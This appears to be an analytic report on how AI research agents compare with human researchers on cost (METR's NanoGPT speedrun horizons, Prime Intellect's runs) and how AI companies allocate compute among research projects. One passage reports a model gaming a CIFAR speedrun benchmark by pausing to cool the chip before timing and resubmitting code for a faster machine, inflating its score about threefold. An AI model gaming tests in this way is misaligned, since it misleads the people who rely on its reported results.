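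A person's costs would rise much less. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, or roughly $170 to $500 per record, compared with about $3,600 of labour. They mostly tested ideas on one chip and used eight only for final runs. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That was true for people who tested their ideas sparingly, but an agent that runs hundreds of experiments in place of careful thought is limited by chips instead. Scarce compute for experiments should therefore favour people over agents like these, at least until agents learn to test as sparingly.

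### Why a second run adds less than the first

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why simply running an agent ten times isn't enough, even if $1,000 spent on the agent finds more than $1,000 spent on a person. In their model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. The agent is a robot that picks low apples quickly but can't reach the high ones, while a person picks more slowly but can reach them all.

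Let s be the share of improvements within the agent's reach. People find improvements at a rate r_H per dollar and the agent at a rate r_A, and x_H and x_A are the sums spent on each. The share of improvements nobody has found yet is

s × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − s) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones, which only people can. If a laboratory spends x on the agent alone, it finds a share s(1 − e^(−r_A x)). Running the agent again for the same sum starts with only e^(−r_A x) of the low apples left, so the second run finds

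e^(−r_A x) × s(1 − e^(−r_A x))

A second run adds the first run's result multiplied by the share of reachable apples that the first run missed, so it adds less when the first run was more thorough.

In an invented example, an agent can reach 30% of the improvements and finds them ten times as fast as a person, with r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1 per $1,000. The first $2,000 spent on the agent finds 25.9% of all improvements, and the next $2,000 finds only 3.5%. A person finds 18.1% with the first $2,000 and another 14.8% with the next $2,000. The agent is ahead until about $3,400 has been spent on each, and this amount is the agent's expenditure horizon.

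The manager should switch to a person well before that point. The next dollar should go wherever it finds more, so the time to switch comes when the agent's return per extra dollar has dropped to the person's:

s × r_A × e^(−r_A x_A) = r_H × (s × e^(−r_A x_A) + 1 − s)

Both sides originally contain the factor e^(−r_H x_H), which cancels. The switching point therefore doesn't depend on how much people have already done. Solving for x_A gives

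x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[ s(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − s) r_H) ]

In the example this is ln(0.27/0.07), or 1.35, so the manager should spend $1,350 on the agent and anything beyond that on people. If s × r_A is no larger than r_H, the agent isn't worth starting.

| Total budget | Agent only | Person only | Agent up to $1,350, then a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| $3,430 | 29.0% | 29.0% | 36.8% |
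| $10,000 | 30.0% | 63.2% | 67.3% |

At the horizon of about $3,430, the agent and the person find the same share of the improvements, but using the agent first and then the person finds about a quarter more than either alone. METR suggests measuring this benefit directly as a *cost saving*. By the time work switches to the person, the agent has found 22.2% of the improvements. Finding these would have cost about $2,510 in human work, so the agent has saved about $1,160, only a third of the horizon. A manager who spent the full horizon amount on an agent would lose most of the benefit.

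In this model, the agent produces a one-time gain and doesn't change the person's later rate of progress, because a person always finds the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar. A stronger agent that can find harder improvements produces another gain. Running the same agent again on the same code achieves very little, so a laboratory would do better to give it a different problem or wait for a better agent.

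The evidence fits Cunningham and Shetty's model only roughly. METR describes the agents' curves as L-shaped, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept gaining a similar amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. A fixed limit on what an agent can reach would make those gains shrink much faster. The model also leaves out the new easy improvements that a human discovery such as Muon creates. And it assumes that progress depends only on thinking, with unlimited compute for experiments, although Cunningham and Shetty mention that compute is limited in practice.

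Before METR's runs, Cunningham and Shetty guessed from public reports that agents could improve well-studied code by as much as a professional would in a week to a month. Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of work at $150 an hour, or about three working days. The starting point, record 78, may explain part of the shortfall, because earlier agents had contributed to it and so had already made some of the easier improvements.

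### Agents that matched or passed the human record

Prime Intellect's agents look far more successful. They worked on a newer track of the speedrun, which fixes the model and data and lets entrants change only the optimizer and related settings. Entrants compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Elie Bakouch of Prime Intellect (*the era of (auto) research*, 2026) considers this closer to research than the main track, because the aim is to find the best method rather than the fastest program.

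Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 set the record of 2,930 steps mentioned earlier, 2% below the human record of 2,990. GPT-5.5 reached 2,950. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 14,000 GPU-hours would have cost $28,000, while METR's figure for a 2% gain by human researchers is $5,000. The comparison is loose because METR's figure comes from the other track. Prime Intellect also used chips that would otherwise have stood idle, so their shadow price was close to zero and even a wasteful search could be worth running.

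The agents relied heavily on other people's ideas. They could read the changes human entrants had proposed, and one of these, a variant called Contra-Muon, became a central part of the winning recipe. Claude found it only because Prime Intellect had restarted the agent, which then checked for new proposals. In a separate attempt, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

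The full cost of the agents' work also includes staff time, because the agents were not fully independent. Prime Intellect's staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, but also to enforce the rules or redirect an agent that had fixated on one method. Claude repeatedly declared its work finished and waited for instructions, and it spent about 22 hours waiting in the first run alone.

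In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported a stricter test of 18 models in 153 runs, this time without internet access. Each agent started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps and was told only that a better method existed. The human record was then 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap between the baseline and the record. Opus 5 closed 53.6%, the open model Kimi K3 52.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%.

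None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and most models came up with similar ideas, but the stronger models tested them better. Weaker models dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run, or blamed the idea when their own code had crashed. Stronger models repeated borderline tests three times and ran eight repeats only when the result looked promising. They also went back to rejected ideas after the recipe changed, and removed parts that no longer helped. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

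Some agents also worked out how to learn more from each test. Rerunning the same code from the same random starting point still gives slightly different results, which Prime Intellect had deliberately not told the agents. In 42 of roughly 100 runs, the agent discovered and measured this variation. It was much smaller than the variation between different starting points, so an agent that compared two recipes from the same starting point could detect smaller differences with the same compute.

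Fable 5's progress slowed but didn't stop. According to the results table in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, it saved 280 steps in the first 24 hours and another 284 over the following 7.7 days, so its daily progress fell to about an eighth of the first day's. An agent that could find only easy improvements would slow down in the same way, but after nearly nine days Fable 5 had evidently not yet found all the improvements it could.

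These results vary a lot from run to run. Two runs of the same model typically ended up 54 steps apart after a day. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising, so the published figures for those models reflect their best runs and exclude the cost of the abandoned ones.

### Why the results differ

Another test, NanoGPT-Bench from the company Intology, seems to contradict Prime Intellect's result. According to Prime Intellect's summary, agents with about 2.7 days on eight H100 GPUs and no internet access made less than 10% of the progress that people had made in five months.

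| Test | Starting point | Access to other entrants' work | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, July 2026 | Record 78 on the main track | Code up to that record | 1.5% faster |
| Intology | Start of a five-month stretch of human progress | No internet | Under 10% of that progress |
| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | Optimizer track, public code | New human proposals throughout | Record, 2% below the human one |
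| Prime Intellect, August 2026 | Tuned baseline on the optimizer track | No internet | 81.7% of the gap to the human record |

The choice of starting point seems to matter a great deal. In two of these tests, Opus 4.8 made METR's heavily optimised code 1.5% faster but cut the steps in Prime Intellect's baseline by 8.3%, from 3,290 to 3,018. The apple-picking model predicts this difference, although the tracks and the agents' tools also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. Code that people and agents have polished for two years has far fewer easy improvements left than a plain baseline.

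Access to earlier work matters at least as much. GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in May, when it could build on human proposals, but got no lower than 3,234 in August without them. It had much less time in August, just over a day, but the difference of 284 steps is five times the improvement it made by itself. The human proposals therefore probably contributed a lot to the May record.

Even without internet access, a model may copy past records that it remembers from its training. METR first ran agents from record 12, set in November 2024, and discarded the results for this reason. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and named techniques from later records. GPT-5.5 used very similar methods without mentioning their source, and METR could not tell whether it had remembered them. None of the models showed any knowledge of the records after number 78, so METR's main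 results are probably free of copying. Fable 5's training may have covered papers on the optimizers that it used in August, in which case its 81.7% would partly measure how well it can recall and apply published work.

The age of the models seems to explain much of the remaining difference. After 24 hours of the August test, GPT-5.5 had closed 8% of the gap, Opus 4.8 had closed 16%, and Fable 5 had closed 41%, although GPT-5.5 ran in a different scaffold from the other two. METR tested nothing newer than Opus 4.8, so its low horizons may not hold for later models.

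Prime Intellect's results can't be turned into an expenditure horizon because nobody has estimated what human progress costs on the optimizer track, and a rough comparison changes greatly with that estimate. Fable 5 used eight chips for 8.7 days, at most about 1,700 GPU-hours, or $3,300 at $2 per GPU-hour, plus the cost of its model calls. It reduced the number of steps by 17%. At METR's usual price of $2,500 per 1%, that much progress would take around $43,000 of human work, so Fable 5 would be much cheaper. But most of its methods resembled published ones, and people importing known techniques needed only $200 per 1%. At that price, the same gain would cost about $3,400, roughly what Fable 5's chips cost.

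### Newer systems and people who use them

At least one other system has made a larger gain on the main track than METR's agents did. An automated research system built by the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5 in June 2026, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*. That is a 2.8% speed-up from a highly optimised starting point, almost twice Opus 4.8's gain and worth about $7,000 at METR's price for human work. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* says the company chose problems with clear scores, quick feedback and little noise, the conditions under which agents do best. Without knowing the cost of the search, we can't tell whether the system was cheaper than a person.

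A similar contest shows a jump between model generations. Entrants train a small network to recognise images in the CIFAR-10 dataset with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible on one chip. Fulcrum (2026), in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, gave three models five attempts each, with 100 million tokens per attempt. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 cut it to 1.83 seconds, a gain of 7.6%, by training on shrunken images first. This technique was common in contests with larger images, but nobody had used it in this one. Both older models also generated the idea but never tested it.

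Fable 5 also cheated more, and more inventively, than the other two. One solution paused for 60 seconds before the clock started so that the chip could cool down and run faster. Fable 5 also resubmitted identical code to try to get a faster machine. The automatic scores showed a 22% improvement, about three times the real one, and Fulcrum needed a lot of human work to separate real gains from false ones. If agents get better at gaming tests as they get better at research, the comparison should include the cost of checking their work.

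METR had published no expenditure horizon for a newer model by the end of November 2026. A larger gap in the evidence is that all these tests compare people with agents working alone, while most researchers now work with AI. METR expects that a person who uses an agent sensibly would achieve more at any budget than either would separately, though it notes that people using AI have sometimes done worse than people without it. In November it piloted a way to study such teams. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning program and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them. Because everyone had an AI assistant, the pilot can compare the two assistants, but measuring how much either one helps would require a third group working without AI.

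## How do AI companies divide compute among research projects?

The largest AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on chips, compared with the $10,000 budget METR gave each agent, and publish little about which projects get them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up competitors. Most publicly available figures therefore come from leaked documents, filings for share sales and outside estimates.

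### Most research compute doesn't go into finished models

The most detailed breakdown is Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI put $3 billion under training, $1.8 billion under inference (running finished models, mostly for customers) and $1 billion under research compute. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research compute over several years in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of the real cost. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, which would make the total $2 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures include a forecast for the rest of the year.

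Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguished training from research. Epoch AI therefore added the two together and called the $5 billion total *R&D compute*. R&D compute is broader than experiment compute because it includes final training runs.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of those final runs. The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, which Epoch thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that all of OpenAI's final runs together made up 9.6% of its R&D compute spending, or about $480 million.

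The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, so it is an upper limit on what the company spent on experiments. At $2 per GPU-hour, that money would buy more than 560,000 tests of 4,000 GPU-hours each, but only about 120 tests a tenth the size of GPT-4.5's final run. A company with this budget can afford almost any small test its staff suggest but still be very short of compute for large ones.

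Smaller companies show a similar pattern. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI compiled their figures and made a rougher estimate for Anthropic from reports in The Information, a technology news site.

| Company and period | R&D compute, with final training | Share used for final runs | Serving customers | Staff |
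|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion | $0.7 billion in salaries |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Unknown | $2.7 billion | Part of $2.9 billion for staff and other costs |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | 22.6% | $38 million | $48 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | 12.3% | $9 million | $72 million |

The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different periods from the dollar figures. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about its video model, Hailuo, and would be about 12% without Hailuo's training run. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether they were right.

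These are shares of spending, and experiments get less computation per dollar than final runs because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs leave chips idle. If final runs got twice as much computation from each GPU-hour as experiments, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would do about 18% of the computation.

### Newer accounts are larger but less detailed

OpenAI's R&D spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot, and $10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft, which rents it computing power. The figures come from leaked accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron shared with the Financial Times, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). The newspaper's unnamed sources confirmed the accounts. R&D spending normally includes researchers' pay and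 every kind of training, so the $19 billion is much more than OpenAI spent on experiments. Epoch AI had earlier cited a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 come from its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Compute was its largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Sacra's *Anthropic* gives $9.86 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, which covers both research and serving customers. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023 (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

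The 2025 estimates can't be used to work out how much of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 went to research. In 2025, the company spent about 60 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, this would have cost $10.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than the entire compute bill. The cost of serving customers must have fallen a lot relative to revenue, but the total bill doesn't show how much was left for research.

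Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin that quarter mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost more than its usual supply. A company pays extra for chips only if it expects them to be worth the higher price, so the shadow price of compute at Anthropic was probably above the ordinary rental price. However, the company may have wanted the extra chips for customers rather than research.

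### People cost less than chips, but how much less is unclear

OpenAI's investor documents projected $700 million for salaries in 2024, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI's Wild Financial Position*, which drew on The Information's reporting. The $1 billion for research compute is about 1.4 times that amount, and the $5 billion for all R&D compute is about seven times that amount.

Both comparisons are inexact, because the $1 billion leaves out most experiments and the salaries probably leave out shares, which are a large part of pay at AI companies. As a rough check, subtracting $5 billion of compute from the $7.81 billion of R&D spending in the leaked accounts for 2024 leaves $2.8 billion for people, data and everything else. If all of that were pay, compute would still cost 1.8 times as much as people.

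If AI could do all of OpenAI's research for free, the money saved on staff would buy 14% to 56% more R&D compute, depending on whether staff cost $0.7 billion or $2.8 billion. But the number of proposals could grow a hundredfold, so testing the same share of them would take much more money than the company saved. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has good reason to spend more on compute.

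### Who decides which projects get chips

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the podcaster Matthew Berman in 2025 that senior executives divide the company's chips between research and products. He said the chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share, and a small team moves chips to new projects as old ones finish. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told the journalist Ashlee Vance later that year that the two research leaders review and rank about 300 projects every month or two.

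If OpenAI had spread $9 billion of R&D compute evenly over 300 projects, each would have received about $30 million a year, enough to justify careful review. But two people can't assess thousands of AI-written proposals every month, so people or software lower in the organization must choose among them. For example, a company's leaders may decide how much compute goes to optimizer research, while the team or its software decides which optimizers to test.

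Within a project, researchers usually run small experiments before large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five anonymous current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Research agents were not yet very useful at the time. The interviewees said that small experiments were standard practice and exposed most bugs before a large run. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

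The interviewees also said that writing the code for a small experiment usually takes longer than running it. AI that codes quickly therefore allows many more small experiments, and each good result adds another candidate for a large one. The queue for the largest runs should grow the most.

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. They treated setting priorities as part of planning experiments, and allocating compute as part of organising training across many chips. Two stressed the importance of organising such training. This skill is vital at large compute budgets but rarely appears in published research, so a language model trained only on public papers would learn little about it. All eight expected AI to automate mainly coding and debugging over the following five years, rather than the choice of hypotheses.

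### Would better allocation speed up research?

Forethought asked its five researchers to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while the compute for experiments grew only at its usual rate. The researchers then estimated how much various improvements would speed up a project. Their estimates for better allocation of chips and staff varied widely.

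| Researcher | Speed-up from better-designed experiments | Speed-up from better allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% |
| 2 | Less than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) | About the same as from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 2 to 4 times | 10 to 100 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | "Doesn't matter very much" |
| 5 | 10% to 15% | 5% |

Researchers who expected little gain from choosing experiments better argued that companies already use their GPUs efficiently, especially for large experiments, and that competent people already make these choices well. One added that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose, and that past experiments are a poor guide to what to try next.

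Later experiments by Wang and colleagues count against that last claim, since records of past experiments made a language model much better at ranking new proposals. But Wang and colleagues tested small models, and the researcher may have been thinking of large runs or new research directions, where records probably help less.

One researcher pointed to *principal-agent problems*, which arise when people acting for an organisation have aims of their own. For example, a team might keep chips for work of doubtful value. Executives can also cause delays when too much information has to pass through them. Yet the same researcher thought most progress came from exceptional experiments, which companies would run despite these problems.

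If so, better allocation would mainly improve the ordinary experiments, which matter less. This premise is hard to check because people remember the exceptional experiments that got chips and have no record of what the rejected ones would have found. Muon's first test, in a public contest, cost a few dollars and needed no one's approval. An equally valuable idea that needed 100,000 GPU-hours for its first convincing result could easily have been denied them.

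### How much compute AI-run research already uses

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much R&D is done by AI itself, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also estimated that AI-driven R&D used about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

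The 12% figure is one company's estimate for one week, and it depends on what counts as AI-driven. For example, a person may choose a question and leave the agent to run the tests, or an agent may suggest an experiment that a person approves. The figure also doesn't show whether an agent can start a large run without permission. If a company let agents launch thousands of small runs but had people approve every large one, the agents' share of compute could stay low even if they made most of the decisions.

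Such a limit would make sense on cost alone. If an agent can use 100 GPU-hours without asking, a bad choice wastes about $200 at rental prices, while an hour of human review would cost about $100. For a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the same hour of review could prevent a waste of $200,000.

### When internal rules waste compute

A company gets the most from its compute when the last GPU-hour is worth the same to every team. Fixed quotas rarely achieve this. If the next run is worth $50 per GPU-hour to one team and about $22 to another, as with the two budgets in the earlier worked example, moving one run of 100 GPU-hours from the second team to the first would gain about $2,800. But quotas let teams plan ahead and save them from arguing for every run.

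Letting researchers trade their shares should fix the imbalance, but it can make very large experiments hard to run. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before leading language-model research at Google, described such a market on the Latent Space podcast in 2024. Researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI laboratories, received credits to buy chip time, and anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade about 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan saw this as a reason Google had not built a model like GPT-3 first. This is one person's recollection, but it is plausible because each colleague faces a definite loss, while the gain from the large run is uncertain and goes mostly to someone else.

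Central control avoids that problem but makes the opposite mistake easier. Once leaders have publicly backed a large project, they may keep funding it even after evidence suggests they should stop. A large run also needs thousands of chips at the same time, so delaying it by a day wastes far more computing time than delaying a small test. Leaders therefore tend to delay the small tests, even though some of them might have shown that the large run needed changing.

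Seniority can distort choices too. Leaders may trust a proposal because they know its author, which is reasonable if past success predicts future success. But in Wen and colleagues' study, experienced researchers picked the better of two ideas only about half the time, so reputation may deserve less weight than it gets. Relying on reputation also puts new staff and AI systems at a disadvantage, because they need chips to build a record. There is little public evidence on how often seniority decides which projects get compute inside AI companies. A company could check how well its reviewers judge proposals by recording each reviewer's forecasts and comparing them with the results.

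Financial targets encourage companies to favor research with near-term benefits. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it wants to keep improving the ratio of its revenue to its compute spending. That ratio fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third. Using chips to serve customers brings in revenue immediately, but experiments only add to the cost until a better model comes out. A manager who had to raise the ratio by the end of the quarter would cut experiments first, starting with those whose benefits were furthest away.

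### OpenAI's promise of 20%

A company can protect long-term research by setting compute aside for it. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years.

The promise was less clear than it sounded, because "to date" ties it to the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and the company's compute was growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI had one unit of compute in the first year and that amount tripled each year, in line with You's estimate that its compute spending triples annually. It would then have a total of 40 units over the four years.

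| What the promise could mean | Share of first year's compute | Share of four years' compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of one unit, spread over four years | 5% | 0.5% |
| A fifth of one unit every year | 20% | 2% |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 20% | 20% |

Under the most generous reading, the team would get 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. OpenAI's wording fits the first two readings better than the third, though many people probably understood it as a fifth of all the company's compute.

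Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI broke up the team. Fortune then reported that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more GPUs.

Leike spoke openly and from direct experience, but gave no figures. The claim that the team never came close to 20% comes from about half a dozen unnamed people who spoke to one publication. Outsiders can't check that claim against any of the three readings without a record of the GPU-hours the team used.

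Despite the promise, the team still had to ask for its chips, and the decision stayed with leaders who also had products to release. A firmer promise would have set an amount for each quarter, let the team use it without further approval, and required a public record. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the GPU-hours and purpose of every job and publish the totals. Anthropic's July estimate that safety work accounted for about 6% of AI R&D compute is a small step in that direction, though that figure too depends on which projects the company counts as safety.

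## How much of the recent speed-up came from extra experiment compute?

In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders from METR examine some of the records that AI companies usually keep private. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

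METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence is one measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale.

| Analysis of the index | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
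|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone are still consistent with one jump followed by progress at the old rate.

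### What METR credited to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this is very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably helped when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it, along with the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, though. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

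METR has said publicly that it is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It also expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months. But a company can avoid a bottleneck by buying more chips, so that forecast does not show how much the extra experiments contributed.

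Anthropic's staff described running many more experiments. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a post by Karthik Tadepalli, quotes one researcher saying people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". If AI lets a researcher test ten ideas instead of one, testing the other nine requires additional chips.

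### Splitting the credit

Tadepalli's post of 28 November 2026 argues that METR gave AI credit for progress that also needed those chips. Tadepalli starts from a formula for the pace of software progress, S:

S = A × L^0.55 × C^0.45

The pace of AI progress can be modelled as A × L^0.55 × C^0.45, a Cobb–Douglas function in which L is research labour (human or AI), C is R&D compute, and A is a constant. The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt's model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With these exponents, doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast (2^0.45), and doubling both makes it twice as fast.

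Now suppose AI multiplies research labour by K. Each GPU-hour becomes more valuable, because there are more or better ideas to test with it. If a unit of progress is worth v and a unit of compute costs c, the company should keep adding compute until

0.45 × v × A × (L/C)^0.55 = c

The left side is the shadow price of compute. When L rises by a factor of K, the shadow price exceeds c, so the company buys compute until C has also risen by a factor of K, which returns L/C to its original value.

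The pace of progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times what it was. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln K = 0.55 ln K + 0.45 ln K

Labour accounts for 55% of the total and compute for 45%, whatever the value of K. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, which attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (0.8 × 0.55) and 36% to compute (0.8 × 0.45). The remaining 20% is unexplained.

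Using logarithms to divide the speed-up between labour and compute is a convention. Doubling labour alone would add 46% to the pace and doubling compute alone would add 37%, but doubling both adds 100%. The other 17 percentage points appear only when both increase, and the logarithmic method splits them between the two.

### If compute gets dearer

The argument assumes that a company can buy any amount of compute at the same price, which Tadepalli concedes is probably false. A company has to find more chips on the market or take them from model training and customers, and either source is likely to get more expensive the more the company takes.

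A rising price means the company buys less, so more of the credit goes to AI. If the marginal cost of compute grows in proportion to C^e, the same reasoning as before gives

C ∝ K^(0.55/(0.55 + e))

The table works this out for several rates of increase.

| Marginal cost each time compute doubles | AI's share of what AI and compute explain together | AI's share of all the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
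| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
| 15% higher | 63% | 50% |
| 50% higher | 72% | 57% |
| Twice as high | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |

By Tadepalli's figures, AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. That matches the middle column, so it shows METR was right only if compute also explains all of the remaining 20%. Tadepalli adds that if labour and compute are poor substitutes, as the staff remarks suggest, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples with every doubling.

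These figures are strong evidence that extra compute caused some of the speed-up. They are much weaker evidence for Tadepalli's main claim, that AI's share is below half, because a price rise of 15% per doubling is enough to overturn it. Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which makes a rise of that size believable.

### Did Anthropic's research compute grow enough?

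A company might also be slow to adjust how it divides its compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI could account for 80% of the speed-up only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and finds this hard to believe because companies like Anthropic review these allocations all the time.

Anthropic's published and estimated spending suggests that the adjustment may have been that small. Compute was already growing fast before the acceleration, so the relevant comparison is with that earlier trend. Anthropic's spending on compute grew roughly fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate it would have reached about $8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and actual spending was about a fifth higher.

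R&D took about 60% of the money in 2025. To reach twice its old trend by the third quarter of 2026, it would have needed nearly the whole bill, with almost nothing left for serving customers. If it kept its 60% share, R&D compute was only a fifth above trend, which would explain about 13% of a doubling in pace:

0.45 × ln 1.22 / ln 2 ≈ 0.13

R&D may have taken a larger share of compute than before. If the cost of serving customers had fallen from 60 to 20 cents per dollar of revenue, R&D compute would have been about a third above trend and would explain about 18% of a doubling. That 18% would fit within the 20% that METR left for everything other than AI.

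This check is rough because the 2025 figures are outside estimates, the filing may count costs differently, and dollars are an imperfect measure of computation. Anthropic could also have moved chips to experiments from other R&D, although the small share that OpenAI spent on final training runs suggests it had few to move. But Tadepalli's 36% would require a large jump in research compute above its earlier growth, which the total bill makes unlikely. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its R&D compute for each quarter since early 2024.

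### Are the exponents right?

Nobody has directly measured the exponents of 0.55 and 0.45. If labour mattered much more, with an exponent of 0.9 against 0.1 for compute, AI would account for 72% of the acceleration even when compute kept pace. Tadepalli considers this split implausible. A company that balances its spending should spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, and Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute.

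Taken literally, this argument leads to a much more extreme result than Tadepalli's 44%. Based on OpenAI's 2024 spending on staff and R&D compute, labour's exponent would be between 0.12 and 0.36. With balanced compute, AI would then account for only 10% to 29% of the acceleration.

But the rule works only if a company can hire as many good researchers as it wants at the going rate. If top researchers are scarce, hiring one more may be worth far more than the salary, and spending understates how much labour matters. The spending figures therefore give reason to doubt an exponent of 0.9, but they can't show that 0.55 is too high.

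### How much faster the researchers would have to be

The same formula shows how much AI must have helped researchers, which gives another way to test the two accounts. Cotra (2026) does this calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using METR's public findings. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

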